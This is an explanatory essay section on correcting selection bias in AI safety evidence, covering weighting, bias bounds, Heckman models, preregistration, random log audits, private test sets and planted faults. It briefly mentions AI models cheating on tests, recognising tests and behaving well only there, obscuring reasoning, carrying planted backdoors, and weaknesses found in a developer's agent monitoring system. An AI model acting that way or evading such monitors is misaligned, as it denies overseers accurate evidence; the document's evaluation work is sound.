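If we reject the anthropic shadow, the ordinary rules of statistics apply, and their results can be much less reassuring than Taylor's odds of 90 to 1. Her odds are so high because she compares a 10% risk with a 99% risk. If the high risk were 50%, survival would favour the low one by only 1.8 to 1. The Cold War lasted about 45 years, and by the rule of three, 45 years without a nuclear war are compatible with a risk of more than 6% a year.

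## Correcting for a filter

Most filters on AI safety evidence are easier to correct for than the filter on evidence from the Cold War, which happened only once and on which nobody can collect more data. Analysts who know how a filter worked can sometimes undo its effect using the data they already have. If they don't know, developers and evaluators can often collect data that hasn't been through the filter.

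### Weighting cases by their chance of being seen

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observed case as several. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* explains it with an example. If people in some group have a 25% chance of getting into a dataset, each one who does gets a weight of 4 (1/0.25), to represent themselves and the three who are missing.

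The same method works on the invented database in which journalists favoured severe incidents and famous developers:

| Developer and severity | Recorded incidents | Chance of being recorded | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, severe | 240 | 60% | 1.67 | 400 |
| Famous, mild | 800 | 50% | 2 | 1,600 |
| Other, severe | 800 | 50% | 2 | 1,600 |
| Other, mild | 64 | 1% | 100 | 6,400 |

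Before weighting, 23% of the famous developers' incidents were severe, compared with 93% of the other developers' incidents. After weighting, the figures are 400 of 2,000 and 1,600 of 8,000, both equal to the true rate of 20%.

This result depends heavily on the 1% in the last row. If the analyst had estimated 2%, the weight would be 50, and 33% of the other developers' incidents would appear severe. With an estimate of 0.5%, that share would be 11%, and obscure developers would look more careful than famous ones.

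The figure is also noisy, because 64 recorded incidents stand for 6,400. The database could easily have recorded 48 or 80 by chance, which would have made the figure 25% or 17%. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but a cap of 20 would raise the figure to 56% and bring back much of the bias.

In practice, analysts usually have to estimate the chances of selection. *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* compared weighting by true and estimated chances in simulated genetic data. Weighting cut the average bias from 73.6% to 24.4% with the true chances, but only to 44.5% with estimates. In other genetic simulations, Gkatzionis and Burgess (2018) found in *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* that weighting could even make a moderate bias worse if the analyst had the wrong model of selection.

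The filtered data can't supply each case's chance of passing the filter. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that calculating the weights takes information about the missing cases, which researchers often don't have. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved that if two variables both affect entry, no method can recover how often one goes with the other from the selected data alone, however large the sample, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

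They also showed which outside data would help. Suppose a database's coverage depends on the developer and the country of an incident, but not on its severity once those two are known. Analysts would then not need an unfiltered record of severity. For each developer, they could take the share of severe incidents in each country from the database, then average these shares, weighted by outside figures for where that developer's incidents happen.

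Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of appearing. If the database had recorded no mild incidents at obscure companies, there would be none to weight, and every incident at those companies would look severe. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* points out that a larger sample doesn't fix this.

Outsiders can correct for the release gate in the earlier example only because the developer made exceptions. It released one in ten of the models that failed a test, so if it chose them at random, counting each one ten times recovers the original total of 100 models in each group. If it had released none of them, outsiders would have needed access to some of the models it held back.

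### When nobody knows the chances

Analysts who can't estimate the chances can still ask how strong a filter would have to be to explain a result. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) gives a formula for this and applies it to a Brazilian study of the Zika virus. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 between infection during pregnancy and microcephaly, a condition in which babies have unusually small heads. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Access to medical care might affect both who has an abortion and which babies have microcephaly, so the omission could have inflated the result.

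For infected and uninfected women separately, the formula is

*(a × b) / (a + b − 1)*

where *a* is the most that the hidden factor could multiply the risk of microcephaly. The other number, *b*, is the most by which the factor's frequency could differ between the pregnancies in the study and the missing ones. Smith and VanderWeele supposed that *a* was 2 for both groups, and that *b* was 1.7 for infected women and 1.5 for the rest. Multiplying the results for the two groups gives

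*(2 × 1.7)/2.7 × (2 × 1.5)/2.5 = 1.51*

Under these assumptions, the filter can't have inflated the odds ratio by more than a factor of 1.51, so the true value is at least 73.1/1.51, or 48.4. For the filter to explain the whole association, all four numbers would have to be about 16.6, or some of them would have to be even larger. Effects of that size are rare in epidemiology.

Most findings are easier to explain away. If released models trained by one method cheated three times as often as other released models, selection alone could explain the difference if all four numbers in the formula were about 2.9. Smith and VanderWeele also discuss heart patients, among whom people of normal weight were about 1.5 times as likely to die within a year as obese people. A version of the formula for conclusions about those patients only uses two numbers, and selection alone could explain that difference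 if both were 2.37.

The bound describes the worst case, so the real bias may be much smaller. It holds only if the hidden factor explains any remaining link between the outcome and selection, and it doesn't cover other errors, such as bad measurements.

The economist James Heckman's selection model gives an estimate corrected for the filter. It fits two equations together, one for whether a case gets into the data and one for the outcome, and estimates how strongly the unmeasured influences on inclusion and on the outcome are correlated.

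*Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* (McGovern, Marra and colleagues, 2015) applied a model of this type to a survey in rural South Africa, where only 35% of women and 27% of men agreed to an HIV test. Some interviewers were much more persuasive than others. If persuasive interviewers also find a higher share of infections, people who are harder to persuade are probably infected more often. The model raised estimated prevalence from 24% to 33% among women and from 16% to 25% among men. The uncertainty ranges were wide, at 27–40% for women and 15–35% for men.

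This assumes that the interviewer affects whether people take the test but has no connection with whether they are infected. Heckman's original version also assumes that the unmeasured influences have a joint normal distribution, which is hard to check. McGovern and colleagues allowed other distributions, but the choice can change the estimate. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, 27% of the women who took a test had HIV, and the corrected estimates ranged from 33% to 39% depending on the model.

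*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's model can work without a variable like the interviewer, though researchers generally recommend having one. Without it, the correction depends on the assumed shape of the equations and the distribution.

Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, reproduced a large correction for men in Zambia, from 12.3% to 20.1%, but found almost none for men in Zimbabwe. The method therefore doesn't always produce a large correction. But nobody tested the people who refused, so the replication can't show that the corrected figures are right.

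To use the model on AI incidents, analysts would need a factor that affects whether an incident gets reported but not how severe it is. A busy news day might work, since it crowds out coverage without making incidents milder. A similar factor is harder to find for a release gate, because most of what affects a release decision is also evidence about the AI model.

### Registering tests and reporting every run

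Developers and researchers can reduce the need for these corrections by committing to how they will judge their results before they see any. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and its developer compares the two on ten independent benchmarks. Each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement by luck, so there is a 22% chance that at least one does. If the developer had to name its main benchmark in advance, the chance of a lucky improvement on that benchmark would be only 2.5%.

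Medicine has tried registering trials in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been publicly registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered in advance, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

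Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level. Unpublished trials probably don't explain the fall, because nearly all trials this large get published. A change in placebo use probably doesn't explain it either, because about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods.

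Kaplan and Irvin still say they can't show registration caused the change. The sample was small, and ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the data don't show how much.

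Registration is still rare in AI. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". That study registered its own plan and reported its deviations. It also found that the choice of scoring method, which registration would fix in advance, could create or reverse an apparent safety effect. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI publication venues don't require registration, and that researchers in other fields recommend it overall, although it can cause more stress and lengthen projects.

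A plan is of little use if researchers have already tried the test privately. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a form that requires researchers to disclose earlier trial runs and commit to the exact model, settings and prompts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether a public plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

Registration also fails if a developer can register a test and never report the result, so a register needs a result for every entry, including the failures. For MacDermott's developers, a pass on the first attempt was very different evidence from a pass on the sixth. The reporting form that Dhar and colleagues propose has fields for the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method, but it lacks a field for how many times the developer ran the test, which would be easy to add.

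### Random audits of use logs

Registration covers planned tests, but much of what matters happens in ordinary use. In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of a company's logs, so an incident's fame or severity doesn't affect whether they see it. Audits can also find incidents that the developer hasn't discovered, which reporting laws can't cover.

An audit can also provide estimates of the recording probabilities needed for weighting. If reviewers drew 500 mild incidents at random from obscure companies' logs and found five of them in the public database, they would estimate that such incidents have a 1% chance of being recorded there. With only five matches, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, but the estimate is still much better than a guess.

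Random audits are poor at finding rare events. Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's initial scan for unauthorised access didn't flag, and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 472,000, could still contain misbehaviour. The reviewers would have to read about 14 million transcripts to lower that limit to 100. A targeted search is better for finding rare events, though a random sample is better for checking whether that search misses a common kind of problem.

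An audit also misses anything the company didn't log, or that the reviewers don't recognise as harmful. The company may behave differently if it knows when the reviewers are coming. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists unannounced assessments as one option, but recommends continuous ones. It also describes the drawbacks, which include the demands on company staff's time and the risk that reviewers see trade secrets.

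Charnock and colleagues describe two pilots that are the closest examples in AI so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither pilot could estimate how often agents misbehave, because one looked for weaknesses and the other studied a single incident.

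### Tests held back from training

To find out whether a model has learned to pass particular questions, an evaluator can split a pool of questions at random, publish half and keep the rest private. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95% of 200 public questions and 80% of 200 private ones. The gap is more than four times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The model has probably trained on the public questions or on something very like them, and the 80% is the better estimate of how often it answers safely.

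Developers can't use the private questions to improve the model, which could be a loss if training on them would have made more models safe. Evaluators also have to keep writing new questions, because old ones leak. Gray Swan keeps the questions for its cheating benchmark private, and Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, which keeps a whole method of detection out of training.

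A private test can become a filter if a developer uses it repeatedly to decide which checkpoint to keep. A model that recognises tests could also behave well on both halves of the pool, which would make both scores too high and leave no gap between them. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

### Planting faults to measure detection

Evaluators can estimate how much a search misses by planting faults for it to find. Suppose they hide 50 faults in a set of models, and searchers find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. The search caught 80% of the planted faults. If it also caught 80% of the real ones, there are about 25 real faults (20/0.8), and the search missed about five.

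With only 50 planted faults, the search's true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%, which would put the number of real faults between 22 and 30. A bigger danger is that the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. If the search catches only 40% of real faults, there are 50 real faults and it has missed 30.

Evaluators can partly guard against this by planting faults of different strengths. They might train some models to deceive users in half of all conversations and others to do so in 5%, then record how often the search catches the fault at each strength. This would show how subtle a fault can be before the search starts to miss it, though only for kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. This method is expensive with the largest models, because each planted fault may need its own training run and the evaluators have to keep the deliberately harmful models secure.

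AI researchers already plant faults in models. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, and OpenAI trained models to obscure their reasoning. These experiments show whether a method can catch or remove particular faults. To estimate how many real faults remain, evaluators would have to run the same search for planted and real faults, without telling the searchers which models contain the planted ones.

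### Checking a reassuring result

Readers usually can't order an audit or plant a fault, but they can do a rough correction themselves. Suppose a company sells a safety test for chatbots and publishes 200 case studies. Of the 100 chatbots that passed the test, 90 caused no serious harm in their first year, compared with 50 of the 100 that failed. The test looks very useful. A reader can check this in four steps:

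1. Name the filter. The company chose which customers to write about.
2. Ask what it discarded. It had an obvious reason to leave out cases where the test was wrong, meaning chatbots that passed and did harm, and chatbots that failed and did none.
3. Write down the four entry chances. The reader might guess that the company published 30% of the cases where the test was right and 10% of those where it was wrong.
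4. Recompute. Dividing each published count by its chance gives an estimate of all the cases.

| Test result and first year | Published | Chance of publication | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, no serious harm | 90 | 30% | 300 |
| Passed, serious harm | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Failed, no serious harm | 50 | 10% | 500 |
| Failed, serious harm | 50 | 30% | 167 |

On these guesses, 75% of the chatbots caused no serious harm whether they passed or failed, so the test is worthless. Even if the exact percentages are wrong, the same thing happens whenever the company publishes its successes three times as readily as its failures. If it publishes successes only twice as readily, 82% of the chatbots that passed caused no serious harm, compared with 67% of those that failed, so the test has some value.

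A ratio of three is plausible, since journals published 97% of the antidepressant trials that the FDA judged positive and 39% of the others, a ratio of 2.5. If only a ratio of 50 could explain the case studies, the reader could reasonably disregard this filter.

Sometimes a reader has no idea what the chances are. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate of a harm when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree on one. The same rule is sensible here. The reader can still ask the company how many customers it had in each of the four groups, and an answer would make the guesses unnecessary.
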